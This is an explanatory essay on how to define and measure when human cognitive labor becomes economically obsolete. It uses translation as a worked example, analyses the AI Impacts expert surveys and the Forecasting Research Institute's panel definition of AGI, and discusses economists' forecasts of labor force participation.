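# How to tell when human cognitive labor has become economically obsolete

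## What "economically obsolete" could mean

Cognitive labor is paid work whose output does not depend on the worker's physical action, such as drafting a contract or writing software. Human cognitive labor would be economically obsolete if adding a person to such work were worth less than it cost, so that nobody paid for it. Forecasters give dates for this event and for full cognitive automation, the state in which machines can do all cognitive labor without human help, but they have no agreed test for either. Several groups have tried to define these events by a measurement and a threshold, but they measure quite different things.

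Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, made an early attempt at a definition in 2005. He proposed replacing the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge mistakes it for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" (reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit). This test would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample of jobs, taken from the public listing America's Job Bank, included paralegals, proofreaders, dishwashers, roofers' helpers and marriage counselors. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and replied that humans do all of them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes a related claim from the same article, that human-level AI would imply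 that machines could take over most of the tasks people do for pay.

Nilsson also qualified the test, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. He reasoned that many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did, so the test should be whether machines could do a job, not whether they actually do it. MIRI suggested running the test by fixing a list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having machines take the exams.

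The test doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable, and it doesn't account for cost. Two decades earlier, Nilsson (1984) had argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil, but machines could pass the employment test without this happening. For example, a machine that can do a paralegal's job for twice a paralegal's salary would pass the test but would not replace any paralegals.

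### Four events under one phrase

"Obsolete" can refer to at least four conditions: machines can do the work (feasibility), they can do it for less than a person costs (cost advantage), employers have switched to them (adoption), or human work earns almost nothing (a collapse of earnings). These conditions aren't always met in this order, since managers sometimes buy a machine on the promise of savings before it delivers any. A collapse of earnings is by far the most demanding condition.

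In economics, marginal product is the extra output from adding one more worker or machine while everything else stays the same. Suppose one more worker adds output worth *v* a day, asks for a wage *w*, and adds overhead *k* for office space, managers' time and fixing mistakes. An employer gains by hiring if *v* > *w* + *k*. Better machines can lower *v*, and the wage can fall with it, perhaps to less than the worker needs to live on. Once *v* drops below *k*, the employer would lose money even if the worker were unpaid.

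Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence uses "supremacy" for a similar point, at which output in a sector would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached it, because a person who advises a chess computer contributes nothing. The newsletter also defines two earlier milestones. At adequacy, machines left alone can just barely keep some output going. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing all the people would. These milestones concern the loss of everybody at once, whereas a wage depends on the loss of one worker, and the effects can differ enormously. Today's farms would produce nothing without any farmers, but many could lose one worker with hardly any drop in output.

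### One occupation, four dates

Translation shows how far apart the four events can be. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database defines an occupation as the set of tasks that goes with a job title. A task is a unit of work, such as proofreading a document. O\*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* treats the two trades as one occupation and lists 17 tasks for it. Some are obvious, such as translating written material into another language. Others are less so, such as settling fees with clients, training other translators, and traveling with tourists.

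In the translation of written text, feasibility came first. WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, compares competing systems, and in some of its campaigns annotators also mark errors in a human translation, as if it were another entrant. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. In 2025 the organizers deliberately chose harder texts, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human translations in the top group for only six of 15 pairs.

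So machines overtook people at translation around 2024, at least in some languages and against the particular translators whose work WMT used. In Chinese to English, the human version had already ranked 12th of 16 in 2023, perhaps as much because that translation was weak as because the machines were strong. Systems that do well on average can also still fail on many uncommon inputs. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading models struggle to translate. One is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Three leading systems translated it into Czech with a feminine word for the nurses, although they must be men. Because the inputs were chosen to be hard, the benchmark doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet such errors. It does show that machines can match a typical human translation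 before they can do every translation a human can.

Cost advantage should be judged by comparing finished products, not drafts. A machine draft costs next to nothing, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists translation among the activities that AI can now perform partly or entirely, and notes how cheaply such labor scales. But some drafts need checking before they can be used. Imagine that a translator charges $200 for a contract. A client who only wants the gist can use the machine draft unchecked and save nearly all of that. Another client pays a bilingual lawyer $150 to check the draft and saves $50. If the checked draft still carries an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of a $10,000 mistake, the expected loss is $100, which brings the total to $250 and makes the human translator cheaper. Checking also takes effort. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialized texts that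 people correct after machine translation, found human evaluation of the results slow and mentally demanding. Machines therefore gain a cost advantage at different times for different texts, such as a restaurant menu and a patent.

Adoption can lag behind both. Zouhar and colleagues observe that the public still regards automatic translation as unreliable two years after the 2024 rankings, and suggest that one critical failure may break a user's trust. Adoption can also be partial. An agency that has a machine write the first draft and keeps its translators as editors has automated a task without eliminating the occupation.

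Earnings might or might not then fall. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, where a machine substitutes for the worker, from augmentation, where it makes an hour of the worker's effort more valuable. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots than before. Cheap translation could do the same for people who certify, edit or negotiate across languages. If it does not, translators will look for other jobs before they accept a dollar an hour, so nearly all of them would leave the occupation and earn ordinary wages elsewhere. Their earnings would collapse only if those other jobs stopped paying ordinary wages too, so a collapse can't be identified by studying a single occupation.

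### From one job to the whole economy

One candidate measure for the whole economy is the labor share, the part of total income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that tracks jobs and pay, raises the possibility that capital will take a growing part of the gains from productivity. But workers can earn more in total even as their share falls. If total income grows from 100 to 10,000 while the labor share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent, workers' income rises from 60 to 100.

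The distinction between share and amount also applies to tasks. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero. Labor income need not fall with it, because AI may raise people's productivity in the remaining tasks, or capital may accumulate, fast enough to compensate.

The older argument from comparative advantage applies even if machines are better at everything. Two parties gain from trade if their relative strengths differ, even when one is more productive at every job. Machines would do the work in which their lead is greatest, and people would do the rest. The argument depends on compute, the computing capacity available to run AI, being scarce. It also implies only that some trade is worthwhile, so the wage could still be too low to live on.

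### Where cognitive labor ends

Each of these measures must also specify which work it covers. Forecasters do this in three main ways: they include all occupations except physical ones, only tasks whose input and output are text, or only jobs that people can do remotely. Suleyman comes close to the remote-work definition in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, where he observes that a vast range of business tasks require only a computer. All three definitions cover someone who translates contracts at home, but they differ on which of that person's colleagues they cover.

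| Work | Non-physical occupation | Text-based task | Remote job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a contract at home | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Interpreting by telephone | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Interpreting at a hospital bedside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Writing up a building inspection on site | Outside | Inside | Outside |

Even the "inside" entries for interpreters are debatable. A sign language interpreter produces hand movements, which are physical work if the definition is read literally, yet O\*NET has one entry for the whole occupation. The bottom row also matters in practice. Fortune (2026), reporting on an MIT study, said AI models generally handle the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance jobs more easily than those of skilled legal and IT jobs. This counts as progress in automating cognitive labor if the boundary is drawn around text-based tasks,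 but not if it is drawn around occupations.

Whether we count tasks or occupations can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. If machines could do 16 of the 17 tasks of interpreters and translators, a count of tasks would give 94 percent and a count of fully automated occupations would give zero. Brynjolfsson uses the example of radiologists. AI may read mammograms better than they do, but O\*NET lists 26 other tasks for them, including comforting a worried patient. Researchers often report an occupation's exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could affect. Workers in a highly exposed occupation could be replaced or could get a raise. An automation rate is a stricter measure. It is the share of tested tasks or projects on which people accept the AI's output as it stands. Like exposure, it measures what AI could do, not how much it is used.

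### What a forecasting question needs

Suppose a forecaster asks whether machines will have made human translators obsolete by 2035. The question needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether this has happened, including which source to use and when to check it.

The source used to judge whether labor is obsolete has to remain usable after the labor becomes obsolete. A statistical agency may merge or drop an occupation once few people hold it. Benchmarks can become unreliable for a different reason. Many automatic scores for translation compare a system's output with a human reference, which made sense while the human was better. Kim and colleagues put deliberate errors into such references, and none of the eight scoring methods they tested reliably detected a wrong name. Sources also have owners, so it would be useful to keep the record that *Definitional alignment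 before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes for every definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): who wrote it, who profits from a given verdict, and who may certify or revise it.

The baseline, meaning the list of work to be automated, has to stay fixed. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes how people stop calling a feat "intelligence" once a machine manages it. What counts as valuable work shifts too, and with better reason, because automated work loses its economic value and people move on to something new, as Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*. Machines might therefore never outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Fixing the list avoids this problem but leaves out work that does not exist yet. Brynjolfsson imagines machines that automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep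 to bloodletting. A question with that list would resolve "yes", even though nearly all the paid work of the modern world would still be to come. A fixed list can therefore measure the end of today's jobs but cannot by itself establish the end of paid cognitive work.

The threshold has to be a number, or at least something two readers with opposing views would agree on. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Aguilera Briones notes that such phrases don't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. For automated AI research, Planned Obsolescence prefers to test whether the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25 percent if it fired its whole technical staff.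 It admits that the number is arbitrary, and warns that for people who expect the event within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining.

A rule for dating an event has to specify whether the date is when the event happened or when somebody established that it had. Human translations lost first place in the 2024 rankings, but Kim and colleagues didn't publish their comparison across the years until November 2026. Some milestones may go unnoticed at the time. For example, machines could become adequate to run a research program without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand one to machines that were only just adequate.

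Finally, the rules must give one correct answer in every plausible future. "Fewer than 1,000 people work as translators" is precise, but it can give the wrong answer. It would resolve "yes" if everybody had learned English, and "no" if machines did all the translating but the law required a human to sign every page.

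## The researcher surveys that gave one event two dates

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of AI researchers about when machines will be able to do all human work. It asked some about tasks and others about occupations. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the 2023 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The surveys are outdated as forecasts but still useful as an experiment, because they show how far a date for full automation can move when little changes except the wording.

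### Every task, every occupation

The task question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question is about "full automation of labor", which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents to both questions were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

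Both definitions therefore combine feasibility with cost advantage, and leave out whether employers switch and what happens to earnings. Used as tests of economic obsolescence, they could give a date that is too early or too late. Machines might do every job better and more cheaply while laws or habits kept millions of people employed. Or customers might stop paying for human cognitive work before either definition was met, since both include physical jobs such as roofing and require machines to be better as well as cheaper. A machine that translated menus slightly worse than a person, for a thousandth of the price, could replace human translators of menus without meeting either definition. A machine's cost advantage can also disappear if displaced workers accept lower wages.

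Anyone who expects machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by some year should expect full automation of labor by about the same year. If machines can do all 17 of a translator's tasks that well and that cheaply, the only work left is fitting the tasks together, which is also a task. But machines could master every occupation and still fail at some task that belongs to none of them, so full automation of labor should, if anything, come slightly earlier.

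### Three waves with the order reversed

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the largest wave, from 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. The team assigned questions at random, and 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two groups must come from the questions, not the people.

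Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with the probability that the event would happen by then. The team fitted a two-parameter gamma distribution to each person's points, which gave a smooth curve rising from zero toward 100 percent, and then averaged the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50 percent.

An earlier version of the paper, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, sets the three waves side by side:

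| Survey | Every task: 10% chance | Every task: 50% chance | Every occupation: 10% chance | Every occupation: 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The occupation date is at least 69 years later in every survey. It is also much less stable. It moved 26 years later between the first two surveys and then 48 years earlier within about a year.

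Some of that instability probably comes from the averaging. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the individual answers and found opinion on occupations extremely polarized. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100 percent. If half of a survey's respondents were certain of full automation by 2050 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't come before 2200, the average curve would sit at 50 percent for 150 years. A few people changing sides would then move the published date from one end of that period to the other. The real answers are less extreme, but the 2116 date is somewhat fragile for the same reason.

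That date is also later than any year that about half of the respondents were asked about. They gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the latest year they considered was 2073. The probabilities for later years came from curves fitted to their answers.

Adamczewski's remedy is to merge the two questions, which gives a 50 percent date of 2073. He found that other writers had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, so a merged figure would at least stop people from choosing the date they prefer. Merging makes sense if both questions are noisy measures of the same belief, but if the respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 isn't their estimate for either one.

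### Why the dates differ

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what explains the gap, but they list some possible explanations. Most of these can be roughly tested against the survey's other answers.

Only the task question asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the chance of full automation of labor reaches 20 percent in 2051, by which time the chance of high-level machine intelligence has passed 50 percent. If disruption explained the whole gap, the chance of avoiding it until 2051 could be at most about 20/50, or 40 percent. The researchers would have had to think it more likely than not that something would hold back AI for decades. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction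 or a similar catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Wars and bans could also interrupt research, but they seem unlikely to account for the rest.

The 2024 version suggests that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This is plausible, since robots have often lagged behind software. But when the same respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, they mostly named desk jobs. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into O\*NET's job families. The five largest were "Computer and Mathematical" with 91 answers, science with 77, healthcare with 56, and then management and the arts, none of which is a family of manual trades.

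The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), supports the same conclusion. It reported median estimates of 10 to 13 years for truck driving, depending on where respondents had studied, and 80 to 124 years for AI research. AI researchers apparently expected their own work to outlast most of the physical work they were asked about, so physical work is probably not what pushed the occupation date past 2100.

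The 2024 version also suggests that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and answered the occupation question as if it were about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds more like a description of workplaces than "high-level machine intelligence" does. On this reading, they expected employers to keep hiring people for roughly 70 years after machines had become better and cheaper at everything. That seems long, but no question in the survey shows who read it this way. If many did, 2116 is a forecast of when full automation will be adopted rather than when it will be feasible, which is what the definition specified.

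The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation of labor, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had picked as one of the last to be automated, so they had just been thinking about a very hard case. Between 2022 and 2023, among people who answered with years, the average date for that last occupation moved about 32 years earlier and the average date for full automation about 38 years earlier (both averages leave out extreme answers). The date for high-level machine intelligence moved only about 12 years earlier. This fits the idea that people based their date for full automation on the hardest occupation they could think of, as the question required, since "all occupations" includes that one.

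Respondents asked about "every task" seem to have pictured ordinary, well-specified assignments rather than the hardest work people do. The survey's 50 percent date for every task was 24 years away, but its date for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away. Taken literally, these dates mean that machines would do every task three years before they did one of those tasks. Other explanations are possible. Different people answered the two questions, and some open problems may be beyond human mathematicians too, in which case solving them isn't a task of "human workers". A future survey could check by asking respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they give a date for every task.

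### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The task date is itself a compromise between two quite different answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), half the respondents to the task question estimated how many years it would be until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the others estimated the probability 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Both groups were describing points on the same kind of curve, so the form of the question shouldn't matter.

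When the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the 50 percent date was 17 years away, but when it fixed the years and asked for probabilities, the date was 34 years away. The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis show the same inconsistency. The median person in the first group expected a 50 percent chance within 20 years, while the median person in the second group expected a 30 percent chance in the same period. The team doesn't know which form is more accurate and weights them equally. The headline year of 2047 therefore lies between the dates from the two forms, about 2040 and 2057, which are further apart than the 13 years by which the forecast moved after the year ChatGPT came out.

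As a third method, the team asked respondents to estimate how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the task date and far from the occupation date. But each estimate covers only one area of AI, and AI might still be unable to run a company even after every area had separately reached human level.

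Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. A large group can be accurate on average even when most of its members are far off, because errors in different directions cancel out. But a question that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction also biases the average.

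### A forecast that nobody can score

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that avoided the word "every" by asking for percentages. Attendees of three AI conferences gave 164 complete responses. The survey defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and asked what share of them AI could feasibly complete. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten.

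Unlike a single event, a percentage can measure progress before the end and show how much depends on the last few tasks. The median respondent put an even chance on AI being able to do 90 percent of human tasks in 25 years, and 99 percent in 50. In that forecast, going from 90 to 99 percent takes as long as reaching 90, which suggests that when AI meets a definition requiring "every" task depends mostly on the last few.

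The five-year forecast was for 2023, and there is no way to tell whether it was right. The definition didn't list the tasks, and people can divide work into tasks however they like. Drafting a contract could be one task or 20. The definition also didn't say how to weight the tasks. Suppose an economy has three million cashiers, whose job has 10 tasks, and 2,000 astronomers, whose job has 30. If machines can do everything the astronomers do and nothing the cashiers do, they can do 75 percent of the unique tasks, but the work of fewer than one worker in a thousand. A literal reading of "unique tasks" favors the 75 percent figure, although many respondents may have had something closer to the share of workers in mind.

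The starting point is just as uncertain, because 21.5 percent was a median opinion, not a measurement. In a more recent study, workers graded AI's output on thousands of job tasks, but nobody made the same measurement in 2018. The ten-year forecast of 60 percent, due in 2028, will have the same problem.

The 2016 survey's forecasts of specific milestones have fared better. Levermore (2023) scored the ones that should have been decided by then. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by that time and that ten had happened. He gave them a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the experts did somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50 percent every time. The score got worse when he shifted all their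 forecasts earlier or later. The experts also did well on translation, where they expected machines to match a fluent but untrained bilingual by 2024, the year human translations lost first place at WMT.

### What has happened since 2023

The 2023 survey is still the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in its FAQ in October 2025 that the results would come soon, but it had posted nothing newer on its blog as of May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel made more recent forecasts, but for a different event.

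Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected the two hardest in mathematics to take longest. They gave machines an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals by 2045, and of solving a long-standing open problem by 2050. They expected a machine to wire a new house sooner, by 2040.

Assessments of AI in mathematics can go out of date within months. Grace and colleagues cite the 2024 AI Index, a report on past progress in AI, which in April of that year still ranked machines below people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so that result alone met neither forecast.

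The two forecasts also differ in how easily anyone could settle them. The 27-year forecast requires a machine to solve one problem from a list of long-standing ones without further human help. The 22-year forecast requires machines to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with those theorems themselves. Solving famous open problems, however often, doesn't meet the last condition, because people have already posed them. Respondents expected the 22-year milestone first, but it is harder to tell when machines have reached it.

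## An expert panel's definition, clause by clause

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts about a more detailed definition than the ones in the AI Impacts surveys. It replaces "every task" with percentages, specifies which workers the machines have to beat, and limits the cost. But a system could meet this definition while employers still had good reasons to hire people.

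The panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts in its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters, so called for their exceptional accuracy in earlier forecasting, and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

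The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Its inference cost, the cost of running it, must also be at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

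The words "a system" require one system to do all the work. If different companies sold the best machine translator, the best machine accountant, and so on through every occupation, machines could do all this work but no single system would qualify. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't qualify either, even if it had already replaced the company's staff.

### The worker to beat

If we rank 1,000 translators from worst to best, the 90th-percentile translator is better than about 900 of them. That is a higher standard than many employers need, because a client who would have hired an average translator can use a machine that is only as good as an average translator. But it is a lower standard than full automation, because about 100 translators could still be better than the machine, and publishers might keep hiring them.

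The definition doesn't specify how to rank people. The fastest translators may not be the most accurate, and a translator who is both fast and accurate may be very bad at negotiating fees. If the machine has to beat the 90th-percentile performer on each task, it is compared with a different person each time, always someone good at that task. Comparing it with one translator who has a strong overall record lets it win easily on the tasks that person does badly.

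Using 2025 performance keeps the standard from rising as people improve. But nobody measured how well the 90th-percentile professional performed in every occupation in 2025, so anyone judging a system in 2050 would have to rely on memory and scattered records. Some of those professionals were also using AI. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted about 4 percent of US work hours in late 2024. It isn't clear whether the comparison worker is allowed to use such tools.

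A fixed standard also stops matching the choice employers face. By 2040, a machine might translate better than the translators of 2025 but worse than a translator working with AI. The machine would pass the test, but employers would still want the translator.

### Ninety percent of which tasks?

The definition covers every non-physical occupation but only 90 percent of the tasks in each. A single occupation that is hard to automate can therefore delay the date of AGI by decades. But AGI in this sense is less than full cognitive automation, because machines could meet the definition while still needing people for a tenth of the tasks in each occupation.

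As in the 2018 survey that asked for percentages, the result depends on how someone divides the work into tasks. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for interpreters and translators, so a machine could fail at one and still pass. If O\*NET had described the same work as nine broader tasks, the machine would have to succeed at all of them, because eight of nine is only 89 percent. If it had listed 40 narrow tasks, the machine could fail at four.

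Counting tasks also treats them as equally important. Suppose a machine can do all but one of a translator's 17 tasks, and that one task takes up 40 percent of the translator's working hours. The machine passes because it can do 94 percent of the tasks, although those tasks take up only 60 percent of the hours.

Because the definition covers "every" occupation, borderline cases could decide the outcome. Nurses and schoolteachers do a lot of cognitive work on their feet, and people could reasonably disagree about whether their jobs are primarily physical. The institute's announcement also mentions no exception for jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, whereas AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore that advantage. If clients will only accept a human priest or therapist, one panelist might conclude that AGI can never exist, while another might judge only the quality of the advice.

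### Five times the cost

Of the definition's clauses, the cost limit most clearly separates it from economic obsolescence. Suppose a translator costs an employer $300 a day, and a machine can do the same amount of translation for $1,200 in computing. The machine is within the cost limit, which is $1,500 in this example, but an employer who switched to it would pay an extra $900 a day.

The switch would make sense only if the machine's translations were worth at least $900 a day more than the translator's. That might be true of a patent application, where one wrong word can be very expensive. It almost certainly wouldn't be true of restaurant menus, so the translator would keep that job.

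"Equivalent human labor" could also mean the labor of the 90th-percentile professional. If that person costs $500 a day, the limit rises to $2,500, more than eight times the cost of the $300 translator most clients would hire.

Inference is only one of the costs of using a machine. The employer may also have to pay for checking its work, connecting it to other software and insuring against its mistakes, and the supplier will want a profit. If inference cost $250 a day and checking cost $100, the machine would be more expensive than a translator paid $300 a day. So even limiting the inference cost to the human cost wouldn't guarantee that machines were cheaper.

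This gap might not last long. If running costs halved every year, a machine that cost four times as much as a worker would cost the same after two years, and a two-year delay hardly matters in a forecast that extends to 2100. The gap would matter more if computing stayed scarce, or if each improvement in ability needed much more computing.

A footnote in the same announcement describes AGI differently, as arriving in the first year when a commercial system outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical tasks in paid work. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but this definition has no cost limit, and a system could meet it while failing completely at a few occupations. Either definition could therefore be met first. The announcement's results refer to the longer definition.

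### Deciding by vote

No statistical agency measures whether machines outperform the 90th-percentile professional, so the institute lets its panel decide. The forecasters had to predict whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year.

A vote produces an answer even when there are no data, and it doesn't depend on a government continuing to count translators. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with reputable data or commissioned research, and use the panel's estimates where data are unavailable. A vote also lets the institute score forecasts that would otherwise be a matter of opinion. Even a panelist who will never accept that AGI exists can make a useful prediction by estimating when the others will accept it.

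The most obvious difficulty is that the panel may not be there to vote. The institute began LEAP in June 2025 as a three-year project, so a vote in 2050 would need a new panel. Membership can also change much sooner. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves.

In a close vote, the result could depend on who had joined the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that 28 percent of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement some of whose members work on risks from AI, compared with 14 percent of those invited. If 80 percent of this group believed that AGI existed and 40 percent of everyone else did, a simple count would give 51 percent, and AGI would exist under the definition. Weighting the votes to match the people invited, as the institute does for its published forecasts, would lower the result to 46 percent, which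 is too low to pass. Weighting has made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall results so far, but those results didn't depend on passing 50 percent.

Panelists might also vote on what "AGI" means to them instead of checking every clause. They could agree too early, because an impressive system had persuaded them, or too late, because they were used to saying no. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2045.

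The institute has itself confused a forecast of opinion with a forecast of events. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23 percent chance that the rapid scenario would best match reality.

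These are different quantities. Suppose one forecaster sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody will, while another is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose it. Both should answer 23 percent, because the scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average outcome they expect. But the first thinks "rapid" has a 23 percent chance of winning the vote, and the second thinks it has none.

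Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report, which now gives the figure as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". But at least one superforecaster said that he had also misread the question, so the 23 percent is probably still a mixture of expected vote shares and probabilities.

The AGI question is better because it explicitly asks for the probability that a majority will agree. The answers are still forecasts of a vote, but the announcement's heading presents them as the experts' expectations of when AGI will occur.

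### The dates

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, so it is earlier than the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If the chance of agreement before 2100 is 80 percent, the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers as if they came from one person.

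The panel gave these forecasts between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and its short-term expectations already looked low before the survey closed. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's later dates are too conservative as well, though we can't infer from an error about 2026 how wrong the panel is about 2050.

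### Very capable machines and a 55 percent labor force

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on what economists think would happen if machines became this capable. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and also included AI professionals, superforecasters and the public. It took respondents about eight hours on average, and the final sample included 69 economists.

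Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming that AI reached one of three levels of capability by 2030. They were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was adopted. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as reliably as people do and at no greater cost, a stricter cost limit than LEAP's.

The main measure of work was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are actively looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025. The table gives the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecast of participation in 2050. The 2050 figure for moderate progress comes from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026).

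| AI progress by 2030 | Example of what AI can do | Probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Surpass all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers | 14.0% | 55.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55 percent of adults to be in the labor force 20 years after machines surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The same economists expect unemployment of 6 percent, so slightly more than half of adults would have jobs.

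Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid-progress scenario. Labor force participation was 62 percent in February 2026. It falls by 7 percentage points with rapid progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress, where an aging population and other trends probably explain most of the decline. Applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which the team rounds down to 10 million.

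Many of those who stay in the labor force would apparently still do cognitive work. Business and analytical jobs, which the survey calls white-collar, made up 20.4 percent of the labor force in 2025, and economists expect about 20 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid. Given the participation rates, about 13 in every 100 adults were in the white-collar labor force in 2025, and about 11 would be in 2050. AI professionals expect the white-collar share to fall further, to 18 percent of the labor force, and superforecasters expect 16 percent.

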